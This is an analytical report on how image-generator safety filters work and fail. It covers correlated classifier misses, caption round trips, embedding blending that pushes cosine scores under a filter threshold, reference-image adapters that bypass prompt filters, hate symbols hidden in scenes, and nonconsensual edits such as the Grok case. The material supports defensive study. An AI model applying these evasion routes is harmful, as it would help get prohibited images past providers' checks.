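To keep the chance that any of ten violating images gets through at 1%, a provider needs a checker with 99.9% recall, far above what the checkers in Jin and colleagues' comparison achieved.

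The calculation counts violating images, which are usually fewer than attempts. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, the generator made a violating image a fifth of the time, and 2% of attempts got one through. At that rate, ten attempts have an 18% chance of getting at least one through. So a generator that rarely makes violating images helps a lot, whatever the quality of the classifier behind it.

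Editing can remove much of that benefit. If the uploaded picture is violating and the edit changes only the brightness, nearly every result will also be violating, and the chance of getting one past the filter in ten attempts rises back towards 65%. The provider can still limit the number of attempts, for instance by watching for accounts whose requests are repeatedly blocked.

### Why errors come in groups

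A classifier's errors on ten versions of the same picture are unlikely to be independent, because the versions share a subject and often a style. If the classifier misses a hate symbol because it never learned the symbol, it will probably miss it in all ten.

How correlated the classifier's errors are should depend on how the user made the versions. Ten brightened copies are almost the same image, so the classifier will tend to give them all the same verdict. Variations generated from an embedding differ in layout, and the prohibited object may be large in one and half hidden in another. A language model used as a filter may also answer differently when it judges the same image twice, which makes its errors more independent and so raises the chance that one of the ten gets through.

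In the extreme case, the classifier catches every version of nine source pictures out of ten and no version of the tenth. Its recall is still 90%, but someone who makes ten versions of one picture now has only a 10% chance of getting any through, in which case all ten pass.

A milder mixture is more realistic. Say that 80% of violating source pictures are easy, and the classifier catches 99% of their versions. The other 20% are hard, and it catches only 54% of theirs. The average is again 90%.

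| Source picture | Chance that at least one of ten versions passes | Average number that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0.1 |
| Hard | 99.8% | 4.6 |
| All, in proportion | 28% | 1 |

The chance of any leak has fallen from 65% to 28%, but on average one image in ten still leaks. In general, when recall varies between source pictures, the chance that at least one version passes is lower than the independent calculation gives for the same average recall. This is because rⁿ is a convex function of the recall r, so its average over the source pictures is higher than its value at the average recall. The provider still leaks as many violating images over time. The leaks are concentrated on the pictures that its classifier handles badly, and a user who has one of those will hardly ever need ten tries.

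Published results show that recall varies, at least between kinds of content. In its September 2026 evaluation, OpenAI reports how often its filters blocked a violating result and how often they let one through. For the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models, these figures imply that the filters caught about 95% of violating results overall, with 99% for sexual content but only 78% for violent or nonviolent wrongdoing. If errors were independent within each category, the chance that at least one of ten violating images passes would be about 6% for sexual content and 92% for wrongdoing. Using the overall average would give 38%, which is far too high for sexual content and far too low for wrongdoing.

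These numbers are rough. They cover the whole set of filters, not just the output classifier, and the wrongdoing percentages are consistent with only about 32 violating results, seven of which got through. OpenAI doesn't report results for repeated versions of one picture, and recall surely varies within a category too.

When a filter misses one version of an image, it is more likely to miss others made from the same source. In the mixture of easy and hard pictures, any given version has a 10% chance of passing. Once one version has passed, the source is probably a hard picture, and the next version's chance of passing rises to 42%. So when a user reports a violating image, the provider should also check other images from the same source.

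Grouping also makes some safety tests less informative than they look. A tester who generates 1,000 images from 100 source pictures doesn't have 1,000 independent results. For estimating average recall, n versions of one picture are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

pictures from different sources, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for two versions of the same picture. In the mixture above ρ is 0.36, so ten versions are worth about 2.4 separate pictures, and the 1,000 images about 236. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more about average recall by adding source pictures than by making more versions of each.

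## Captioning an image and generating from the caption

A caption round trip turns the bicycle photograph into words, such as "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall", and then turns the words into a new picture.

Some products have done this with every upload. Whisk, an experiment that Google opened to US users in December 2024, took pictures as prompts. Google's language model Gemini captioned each picture, combined the captions with anything the user had typed, and passed the combined text to the image generator Imagen 3. According to Google's launch post, *Whisk*, the aim was to capture a subject's essence rather than copy it. Google warned that a person in the generated image might have a different height, weight, hairstyle or skin tone, and described this as intentional. In February, Google (2025) opened the product to more than 100 other countries.

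### How much a caption can carry

Call the source picture X, the caption C and the new picture Y. The generator gets C and nothing else that depends on X, so the three form a chain, X → C → Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds for any such chain:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; C)

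In plain words, the new picture can't reveal more about the source than the caption does, however good the generator is.

Suppose the photographs in a set differ only in the bicycle's colour and its kind of lock. There are eight equally common colours, so the colour takes 3 bits to record, and four equally common kinds of lock, so the lock takes 2. If the caption gives only the colour, a picture generated from it can preserve at most 3 of these 5 bits about the original. The generator may still draw a lock, but it will match the original a quarter of the time, as often as a random guess would.

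Real captions hold far less information than pictures. A caption of 200 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry at most 200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits, and ordinary sentences carry much less. An uncompressed photograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels takes up about 25 million bits.

The inequality limits what the new picture reveals about the source, but not how detailed or harmful the new picture can be. A generator that learned a famous painting in training may reproduce it closely from its title, which is only a few words long. Whether a picture breaks a policy can depend on a single bit of information, so a caption may keep the part of an image that violates the policy while losing nearly everything else.

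In *Learning How to Ask*, Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured what captions lose. They took 200 random samples from VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures. GPT-4V answered 82.0% of the questions correctly from the pictures, while GPT-4 answered 63.2% correctly from GPT-4V's detailed captions alone. The researchers then had GPT-4V improve each caption over four cycles by comparing the original picture with one that DALL·E 3 had generated from the caption. This raised the score only to 65.2%, or about four more correct answers in 200. Newer models probably lose less.

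Adding words to a caption helps, as long as the model writing them can look at the source image again. Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Reconstruction Game*, had one model describe a target picture to an image generator that never received the picture. After each attempt, the describer compared the result with the target and wrote a correction of up to 200 tokens, for at most ten turns. Each of the two describers, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B, worked with two generators, one from Google and one from OpenAI. The targets included photographs, charts and geometric diagrams.

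The quality of the result depended mainly on the describer, and the generator determined whether the corrections helped or hurt. Graphs of functions and geometric diagrams were the hardest. The automated scores are only a rough guide, because even the best judge showed only slight to fair agreement with people's preferences.

These corrections don't violate the inequality, because C is now the whole conversation, which can carry more information about X than the first message did. A prompt filter that reads only the latest message would miss much of the information available to the generator.

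Developers treat the loss as a defect and have built tests for it. *UniGame* (2025) has a model caption a picture and then rebuild it from the caption. *UniCorn* (2026) uses a test of 1,401 items in which the model draws a picture from a written instruction and then answers questions about what it drew. As models get better at such tests, their captions should preserve more of the source image, including anything objectionable in it.

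### What the generator fills in

The caption "a person smiling" gives no age, but a picture of a person has to show one. The generator fills in details the caption omits using patterns in its training data, and the results can be heavily skewed.

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) put two large sets of labelled photographs through one captioning round trip. LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model, described each person's activity or emotion in at most 50 to 60 words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated a new picture from the description. The descriptions mostly used neutral words such as "person" and "they" and rarely mentioned age or ethnicity. The table shows how the make-up of the set of face photographs changed.

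| Group | Source photographs | After one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Happy faces, female-presenting | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Happy faces, aged 40 or over | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Happy faces, Asian-presenting | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Sad faces, Asian-presenting | 18.1% | 0.4% |

The source photographs came with labels, while a vision-language model labelled the generated images. This difference may account for part of the change, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 18.1% to 0.4%. The changes didn't always follow the familiar stereotype. In the other set, the share of women in pictures of sport rose from 9% to 20%.

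The round trip also changed how recognisable the subject was. LLaVA-NeXT identified happiness in about 84% of the happy source faces but only 53% of the generated ones, even though the descriptions were meant to cover emotion. For sport, its accuracy rose from 70% to 82%, perhaps because the generator drew more typical scenes than the photographs showed. A prohibited subject could likewise become harder or easier to recognise in the new picture.

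### Repeated trips

Each further trip gives both models another chance to change something. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, compare this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. They took 400 pairs of everyday concepts, such as a cow and a can of cola, and had DALL·E 3 draw each pair and GPT-4o describe the drawing for five rounds. They ran every game three times and scored how well concepts A and B stayed together:

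F(A, B) = number of descriptions containing both A and B / (r × n)

Here r is the number of repeats and n is the number of rounds. A pair that appears together in 12 of its 15 descriptions scores 0.8.

Of the 400 pairs, 246 scored below 1, meaning that at least one description of each of these pairs lacked a concept. Even a single concept disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of five-round games, or about 6% per round if the risk were the same in every round. Some other combinations broke down more often than the simple pairs, including subjects painted in the style of Van Gogh (77% of cases) and subjects shown on a television screen (74%). Subjects made of wood broke down in only 56% of cases.

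Among the 246 pairs whose concepts separated, F had almost no correlation with the concepts' similarity in meaning (0.05) and only a weak one with their visual similarity (−0.18). A developer who wants to know whether a prohibited combination survives captioning and regeneration would therefore have to test it.

*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that when captioning and generation were repeated, the images moved away from the source image until about the tenth generation, then stayed at a roughly constant distance from it. Dogan and colleagues used only one round trip per photograph in their main experiments because consecutive images were very similar from early on.

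A loop can settle down and still end up far from its source. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, ran 700 loops of 100 steps each, starting from varied prompts. They measured change as cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine between two embeddings. Once the loops had settled, consecutive steps were only about 0.13 to 0.22 apart, but the distance from the starting prompt had grown to about 0.85.

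One loop began with a prime minister working on a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The final descriptions from all 700 loops fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. A subject that violates safety rules would probably not last long in such a loop, but few users would caption and regenerate a picture 100 times, and doing it once preserves much more of the original.

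Hintze and colleagues also tried every combination of four describers and four generators. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of generator only 0.2%. Hakimov and colleagues likewise found that the describer mattered more. A company that changes its captioning model should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the generator stays the same.

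### Two opposite effects on safety

None of these studies measured how a round trip affects safety filters, and no other published test appears to have done so. The safety effects described here are inferences from how the process works and from the experiments above.

A round trip can make a picture safer. If the cyclist in the photograph has a small offensive badge on their jacket and the caption is about the bicycle, the badge will probably disappear. A private person's face is also unlikely to stay recognisable, because a short description fits many faces. If the caption names a famous person, however, the generator may have learned what they look like. An artist's style will also tend to fade unless the caption names it or describes it well.

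The same loss removes evidence that safeguards rely on. The new picture won't carry over the source's watermark or file metadata, because the caption doesn't include them, and it would match the source's fingerprint only by accident. The system may also discard the user's own words. If a request makes a harmful purpose obvious but the system passes on only a neutral caption, a filter at the generator can't detect that purpose.

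The generator can also put back something the caption left out, or add something that was never in the source image. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) mentions earlier research on "harm amplification", in which a generator adds harmful content to a picture although the prompt seemed safe. That research was about prompts in general, but a machine-written caption is also a prompt.

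Take the provider that bans pictures of clowns. The table shows four ways a round trip could go.

| Source picture | Caption | Likely new picture | Where a filter could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clown | "A clown in a park" | A clown | Prompt or finished image |
| A clown | "A circus entertainer with a painted face" | A clown | Finished image, or the prompt if the filter can infer the subject |
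| A crowd with one small clown | "A crowded park in summer" | No clown | Not needed |
| An acrobat | "A circus performer in a park" | Possibly a clown | Finished image |

A little arithmetic shows how these cases combine. Let m be the chance that the caption mentions the prohibited subject, a the chance that the generator draws the subject when the caption mentions it, and b the chance that it draws the subject anyway. The chance that the new picture shows the subject is

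m × a + (1 − m) × b

With invented values of m = 0.8, a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the chance is 73%. A prompt filter that blocks 90% of the captions that mention the subject, and none of the others, lowers it to 8.2%. If the filter blocks 99% of those captions, the chance falls to 1.7%, and most of that comes from captions that never mentioned the subject. Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave 1%, which the provider could reduce only with an output classifier or a change to the generator.

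The value of b isn't always small either. The descriptions in Dogan and colleagues' study rarely specified gender, but the generator still drew happy people as women 92% of the time. If a generator associated a harmless phrase with a prohibited subject that strongly, checking captions would do very little.

### The caption as a checkpoint

Unlike image variation, which uses no text, a captioning round trip produces a written description of the image. A company that runs both the captioning and the generation can check the uploaded image, the caption and the generated image.

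For this to work, the company has to send the machine-written caption through the filter. If the filter checks only what the user typed, "draw this again" will pass, and the caption will go to the generator unchecked. Google doesn't mention in its description of Whisk whether a filter checked the captions. Whisk let users edit the captions and the final prompt, so a check made straight after captioning would have missed later changes. The final prompt is the best text to check, because it is what the generator receives.

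The instructions given to the captioning model also matter. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o to filter out prohibited content when it described pictures. In a product, such an instruction could keep harmful content out of the new picture. It could also produce a caption that sounds harmless but contains enough hints for the generator to restore the content, and that caption would give the prompt filter less evidence than a blunt one. A provider could avoid this by having the model write a second, frank description for the filter alone, though that would require extra computation.

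The checkpoint is weaker when the user captions a picture with one company's tool and pastes the text into another company's generator. The second company can filter the text it receives, but it can't check the original caption, which the user may have rewritten, or the source picture, which it may not know existed. The first company has the picture but can't check the generated image. It also can't refuse to caption all disturbing pictures, because a blind person may need an accurate description of a violent news photograph.

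Google has since moved away from relying on captions. According to the product-listing site Product Hunt, a later version of Whisk added a "Precise Mode", which gave the uploaded pictures directly to the generator so that the results stayed closer to them. Google closed Whisk on 30 April 2026 and moved its main features to Flow, its platform for making images and video, as announced in *Whisk is moving to Flow on April 30, 2026* (2026). Flow includes the image generator Nano Banana, according to Google's *New ways to create and refine content in Flow*. Hakimov and colleagues used a version of Nano Banana that accepts pictures as well as text. A generator that receives the picture itself can reproduce it more faithfully and doesn't need a caption, so a provider that wants a description for its prompt filter has to generate one separately.

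## Blending images and steering generation with a reference image

A generator that takes pictures directly can often take more than one, such as the red bicycle and the Delft tile. Depending on the system, it may mix the embeddings of the two pictures, take the subject from a picture and the setting from the text, or use a picture only for its layout.

### Between two embeddings

The simplest kind of blend mixes image embeddings. Ramesh and colleagues picked a point between the CLIP embeddings of two pictures and gave it to DALL·E 2's decoder. The resulting images combined content and style from both pictures, and moving the point closer to one embedding made the result more like that picture.

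They didn't pick the point on a straight line. Only the direction of an embedding affects its cosine with another, so one can treat embeddings as points on a sphere and travel along the surface. Let a and b be two embeddings of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The point a fraction t of the way from a to b is

s(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] b

The formula, which comes from computer animation, turns the embedding by equal angles for equal steps in t. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) recommended it for image generators because a straight line between two typical points in a space with many dimensions passes through regions where typical points almost never lie, and pictures generated from the middle of such a line were weak.

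Ramesh and colleagues could set the decoder's noise so that the ends of the path reproduced the two source pictures. They could also draw the noise at random to get any number of different blends from one pair.

Suppose two source pictures have embeddings 60° apart. A filter stores one concept, which points in the same direction as the first picture's embedding, and blocks any embedding whose cosine with that concept is above 0.9. At the midpoint, both weights in the formula are sin 30° / sin 60°, or about 0.577. The concept has a cosine of 1 with the first source and 0.5 with the second, so its cosine with the blend is 0.577 × 1 + 0.577 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87. This is below the threshold, so the blend passes the filter even though the first source would not.

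| Position between the sources (t) | Angle from the concept | Cosine | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first source) | 0° | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.25 | 15° | 0.97 | Block |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.87 | Pass |
| 0.75 | 45° | 0.71 | Pass |
| 1 (second source) | 60° | 0.50 | Pass |

A similarity threshold blocks images whose embeddings fall within a certain angle of the prohibited concept's embedding, and mixing in something unrelated increases that angle. Cosine similarity can drop because the prohibited subject has faded or because something else has been added beside it while it remains fully present, and the filter can't distinguish these cases from the score alone.

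The example doesn't address whether the blended image breaks the policy. If the first source shows a clown and the second a lighthouse, the midpoint might give a clown by the sea or a brightly striped lighthouse, and passing the lighthouse would be correct. The example also assumes that the finished picture has the same embedding as the blend. An output classifier computes a new embedding from the picture, and if the decoder has drawn an obvious clown, that embedding could well be back inside the cone.

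The numbers are also unrealistic, since Stable Diffusion's safety checker used thresholds of about 0.2. For sources 60° apart, the midpoint's cosine with any concept is 0.577 times the sum of the two sources' cosines. Sources that score 0.30 and 0.10 produce a blend that scores 0.23, which a threshold of 0.20 still blocks. Two sources that score 0.18 would each pass, but their blend scores 0.21 and the filter blocks it. Blending weakens what only one source contains and can strengthen what both share, so it doesn't always get a prohibited subject past a filter.

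### Adapters that read a reference image

Stable Diffusion originally took its instructions only from text. *IP-Adapter* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described a small add-on that lets it also use a reference image, without changing the original model's weights.

CLIP first turns the reference image into an embedding. A small trained network then converts the embedding into four vectors, each the same size as the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. Stable Diffusion normally reads those words through a mechanism called cross-attention, in which each region of the unfinished picture works out how relevant each word is to it and takes in a weighted mix of their information. The adapter adds a second attention layer beside every existing one, which does the same with the four image vectors. The model then adds the two results:

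Z = Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + Attention(Q, K_image, V_image)

Q represents the unfinished picture, K is what Q is compared with, and V is the information added to the picture. Earlier adapters fed text and image vectors through the same layers. Ye and colleagues argue that because those layers had been trained on text, they lost information specific to the image and often gave only coarse control, for instance over style. Their adapter, which has separate layers for images and about 22 million parameters, performed about as well as models that had been fully retrained to accept pictures.

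The equation also shows the limits of a prompt filter, which checks only what goes into the first term. If the text describes a setting and the picture supplies the subject, the text can be accurate without mentioning that subject, which might be a teapot, a pet or, with far more at stake, a real person.

Because the original model stays frozen, the same adapter also works with custom versions that others have trained from it. Anyone who runs the model locally can add an adapter. A developer who tests only the original model with text prompts therefore learns little about how it behaves with a reference image.

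Some methods choose which features to take from each picture. *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) does this inside IP-Adapter's embedding space, assuming that different features partly occupy different dimensions. The resulting blend may not lie on the arc between its sources, so the angle between the sources is a poor predictor of how a filter would score the blend.

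### Control images

A control image steers the layout. It can be an outline drawing, a stick figure in a certain pose, or a depth map, in which the brightness of each point shows how far away it is. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced a widely used design called ControlNet. They locked the original model, copied its encoding layers, and trained the copy to read control images. For one block of the model,

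y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

Here x is the data entering the block, F is the locked original, F′ is the trainable copy and c is the encoded control image. Z₁ and Z₂ are connecting layers whose weights start at zero. They contribute nothing at first, so y = F(x) and the model behaves as before. The control image gains influence only as the connecting layers learn, which protects the original model from random disturbance early in training.

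The researchers also replaced half the prompts with empty text during training so that the copy would learn to recognise the content of a control image from the image alone. The finished system works with or without a prompt and can follow several control images at once, such as a depth map and a pose.

Control images, like crude strokes of colour, contain little that an input-image check can assess. A stick figure with its arms out could become a dancer, a scarecrow or a juggling clown, depending on the text or another picture. The outline of a bicycle is easier to recognise, but it is only a few lines on a plain background, and many classifiers were trained on photographs. A provider could train a classifier on control images, which would help with recognisable outlines, such as a prohibited symbol, but not with the stick figure, which is harmless on its own.

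### When the sources are harmless and the blend is not

Take the provider that bans pictures of clowns, and three requests that each blend two permitted pictures.

| Source pictures | Blend | Under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Face painted white, red ball | Clown | Prohibited |
| Face painted white, striped jersey | Mime artist | Permitted |
| Reindeer, red ball | Reindeer with a red nose | Permitted |

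A check that evaluates each source image separately can stop the clown only by blocking the white face or the red ball. Blocking the face also stops the mime artist, and blocking the ball also stops the reindeer. A better threshold or more training data wouldn't let the check get all three requests right, because the violation appears only when the two images are combined.

The provider has to check the source images together or check the finished image. It can't list the bad pairs in advance, since even 1,000 permitted pictures make 499,500 pairs, but it only needs to check the pair the user uploaded. The check also has to include the instruction, because "put the ball on his nose" and "put the ball on the table behind him" produce different images from the same two pictures.

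Researchers have only recently begun to test this systematically. *UniSAFE* (2026) describes itself as the first benchmark to do so for generators that combine several images.

Models that process several pictures at once vary greatly in how well they detect such combinations. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, tested them on 287 unsafe and 287 safe sets of pictures like those in a social media post. In the unsafe sets, every picture is acceptable on its own, but together they imply something prohibited, such as violence or a trade in illegal goods.

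| Checker | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation (pictures joined into one) | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (pictures joined into one) | 58.5% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The researchers joined the pictures for the commercial moderation services because those services accept only one image at a time. Joining them lowered GPT-5.4's recall by 17 points, so a provider that pastes its users' uploads into one picture to save money would probably catch fewer harmful combinations. But joining can't fully explain the moderation service's low score, because GPT-5.4 still caught more than three times as many harmful combinations as the service did from joined pictures.

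Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most unsafe sets but also flagged a third of the safe ones, which few providers could accept. GPT-5.4 flagged 6.3% of the safe sets, but even at that rate, most blocks would be mistakes wherever harmful sets are rare. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also helped to label the sets, which may have inflated their scores.

The researchers trained their own guard, MiShield, on examples that name the important objects in each picture, explain how they relate, and then give a verdict. Qwen3-VL-8B, the open model they started from, caught only 45.0% of the unsafe sets before this training. Removing the sentence about the objects lowered accuracy more than removing any other part, but only from 91% to 88%. MiShield trained on sets from the same collection as the test sets, so it would probably do less well on unfamiliar ones.

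These results cover sets of separate pictures, but a generator that blends them also produces a finished image. In the clown example, that image shows the ball on the face, so an output classifier only has to recognise a clown rather than infer how the two pictures relate.

### Messages hidden in a scene

An output classifier can also miss a violation that is already in the finished image. Image generators can arrange the parts of an ordinary scene to form a word or symbol. In a well-known example, a crowd in a city street at night spells "OBEY" when seen from a distance. Most such pictures are harmless, but some people have used the technique to spread hate symbols.

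Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested whether filters notice hate messages hidden in images. They combined 62 messages (23 slurs and slogans and 39 pictures of symbols) with 30 harmless scenes to make 1,860 images. Three of the researchers then looked for the messages, and at least two of them recognised the message in 1,571 images. They saw it straight away in 1,031 of these, but needed an altered version of the picture, such as a smaller one, for the other 540.

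The study tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models. Every image in this test was hateful, so the accuracy the researchers report is the same as recall. The best classifier, Q16, caught 24.5% of the hidden symbols and 20.9% of the hidden slurs and slogans. When the same messages were shown openly, it caught 84.6% and 69.6%. The best result from a vision-language model was 10.2%, by LLaVA-Next on slurs and slogans, with a prompt that guided it through the search step by step.

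GPT-4o had the most striking drop. It flagged every message shown openly, but on average only 2.3% of the hidden slurs and slogans and 3.2% of the hidden symbols, even though two of the three prompts used for those averages told it to look for hidden patterns. Even among images whose message the researchers had spotted immediately, it flagged only about 5%.

Even the best scores may overstate how well the filters detect hidden messages. The main test had no harmless images, so it can't show how many flags were responses to the hidden message. In the hate category of UnsafeBench, Q16 wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless pictures, not far below its score here. LLaVA-Next flagged only 8.7% of the slurs and slogans shown openly, so its 10.2% on the hidden ones is weak evidence that it read them.

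Qu and colleagues asked the models to name what was hidden, to find out whether they had missed the messages or had seen and misjudged them. In 260 scenes that hid only a digit, the best model, Gemini 2, got 9.5% of the digits right, and GPT-4o got 7.4%. A stricter or clearer policy would therefore have made little difference to these models, because they mostly didn't see the shapes it would apply to.

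A hosted generator has a better chance of stopping such a picture before generation than these results suggest. Each image in the study was made from a picture that showed the message openly, and an input-image check as good as GPT-4o would have flagged all 62 of those source pictures. But the researchers assumed that the person making the images had full control of the model and so could switch such checks off. A social network where somebody later posts the result can check only the finished picture.

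### Why the models missed the messages

Qu and colleagues mainly blame the image encoder, which computes the embedding. The open models they examined all use a vision transformer as their encoder, in most cases CLIP's.

CLIP's embeddings grouped the images by scene, regardless of the hidden message. An image's embedding was closer to the text describing its scene than to the text of its hidden message. The researchers then mapped which parts of one picture CLIP connected with different phrases. CLIP matched "truck" and "red bricks" to the right places but failed to locate the symbol that the whole scene formed.

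They offer three likely reasons. CLIP was trained on pictures collected before AI-generated illusions became popular. The captions in its training data usually describe the most obvious things in a picture. CLIP also gives a picture the same embedding whatever the question, whereas a person who suspects a hidden shape can step back and look again.

Their training experiments fit this explanation. They trained classifiers on about 2,400 illusions, half hateful and half harmless, and tested them on about 600 more. Two methods that left CLIP unchanged were right 62% and 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When training also changed CLIP, accuracy rose to 82% and 94%.

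A later paper, *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026), suggests that CLIP's embeddings capture more of the hidden message than this implies. Chen and Soydaner left a smaller version of CLIP unchanged and trained a different kind of classifier on top of it, which compares each picture with a library of known messages. Using only the original pictures, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, which is the average of the share of hateful pictures it caught and the share of harmless ones it passed. When it also used several altered versions of each picture, it reached 93.2%. The unchanged embedding must therefore contain a fair amount of information about the hidden message, just as the embedding of the apple that CLIP labelled an iPod still contained information about the apple. The classifier did worse on families of symbols that it hadn't seen in training.

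So the encoder does seem to favour the scene, but part of the failure comes from how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output. Both explanations are guesses for GPT-4o and the other commercial models, because their encoders aren't public.

No results appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026 on these hateful images. Chen and Soydaner compare their method with the scores from 2025. The nearest recent evidence is in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures of classic optical illusions to weaken each illusion, then took the majority of five answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which got 90.5% of 630 test items right. Classic illusions mislead people about properties such as length or colour, so a model that handles them well could still miss a word formed by a crowd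 of people.

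## Edited photographs of real people

When a reference image shows a real person, the harm falls on someone whom friends and colleagues can recognise. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) are concerned about intimate images of identifiable people who never agreed to them, because such images immediately damage those people's reputation and mental health. They take no stance against AI-made erotic pictures in general.

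Filtering is also harder when the picture shows a real person. A provider might normally allow the finished image, such as a woman in a bikini on a beach, and the only thing wrong with it may be that she didn't agree to the edit.

### Consent is not in the pixels

Suppose Mia uploads a photograph of herself and asks an image editor to dress her as a clown for a party invitation. A colleague uploads the same photograph with the same instruction and posts the result to mock her. The two finished pictures could be identical, in which case an output classifier given only the picture has to score them the same.

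No classifier can distinguish Mia's picture from her colleague's, though a better one could have distinguished the football supporter in face paint from a clown.

More generally, let S be the classifier's score and t the threshold for blocking. If edits made with and without consent look alike, so that S has the same distribution in both groups, then for every threshold

P(S > t | no consent) = P(S > t | consent)

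The left side is recall, and the right side is the share of legitimate edits that the filter blocks. To catch 90% of nonconsensual edits, the provider would also have to block 90% of consensual ones. Real pictures probably differ a little between the two groups. If consensual edits more often start from studio photographs, the classifier could do slightly better, but only by relying on circumstantial evidence of consent, which would be unfair to people who edit their own snapshots.

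A provider can avoid the question by banning a whole class of pictures, such as all realistic nudity, and accepting that it will also refuse some harmless requests. Banning swimwear is harder because clothes shops want to show it on their customers.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The enacted wording, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), requires consent to be explicit and to cover the particular generation or manipulation. Posting a holiday photograph therefore doesn't count as agreeing to an edit of it. The table shows what decides whether the ban covers an edited picture of an adult, and where a provider could find the evidence.

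| Condition | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The picture realistically shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity | Finished picture |
| The edit exposed more than the source did, or changed the sexual activity shown | Source and finished picture together |
| The person is real and identifiable | Partly in the pictures, though a generated face can look real |
| The person did not agree to this edit | Outside both pictures |

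Brightening a photograph that already shows nudity, or changing its background, falls outside the ban. An output classifier can't distinguish such an edit from one that removed somebody's clothes, because the results may look the same. A filter that compares the source with the result can, but the comparison doesn't show whether the person agreed. The regulation calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent in systems intended to make intimate images, which means keeping a record separate from the picture.

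The law treats sexual abuse material depicting children separately. That ban applies regardless of consent and exempts only uses for which national law provides a defence, such as police work or testing whether a system complies.

### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is built into his social network X. In December 2025, X added a Grok feature for making and editing images. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* describes how users could type a request under any photo on the network and get a realistic altered version. They didn't need to be in the photo or to have posted it. According to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*, a simple command could swap someone's clothes for a bikini or lingerie, and users flooded the service with such requests for days.

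xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was urgently fixing them. It was responding to a report about images of minors, which it called illegal and prohibited, so this was not an admission about edits of adults.

On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image functions on its network to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that several news outlets still found similar functions elsewhere, including on Grok's own website. A paywall may reduce the number of requests, but a subscriber is no more likely to have the consent of the person in the photograph. The following week, X said that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

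Two outside groups tried to measure the scale. Bouchaud examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made three million sexualised images within days, according to LexisNexis (2026).

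The researchers, like a filter, could classify only what the pictures showed, so neither figure counts edits made without consent. Some users may have edited photographs of themselves. The figures also can't confirm each other, since one is a share of a sample and the other is an estimated total. But they do show that sexualised pictures were a large part of what people made with Grok in those weeks.

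### What regulators and courts have done about Grok

The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Three days later it welcomed X's new measures but kept the investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. The EU followed on 26 January with an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) reports that the Commission considered X's fixes insufficient and that X could face a fine of up to 6% of its turnover.

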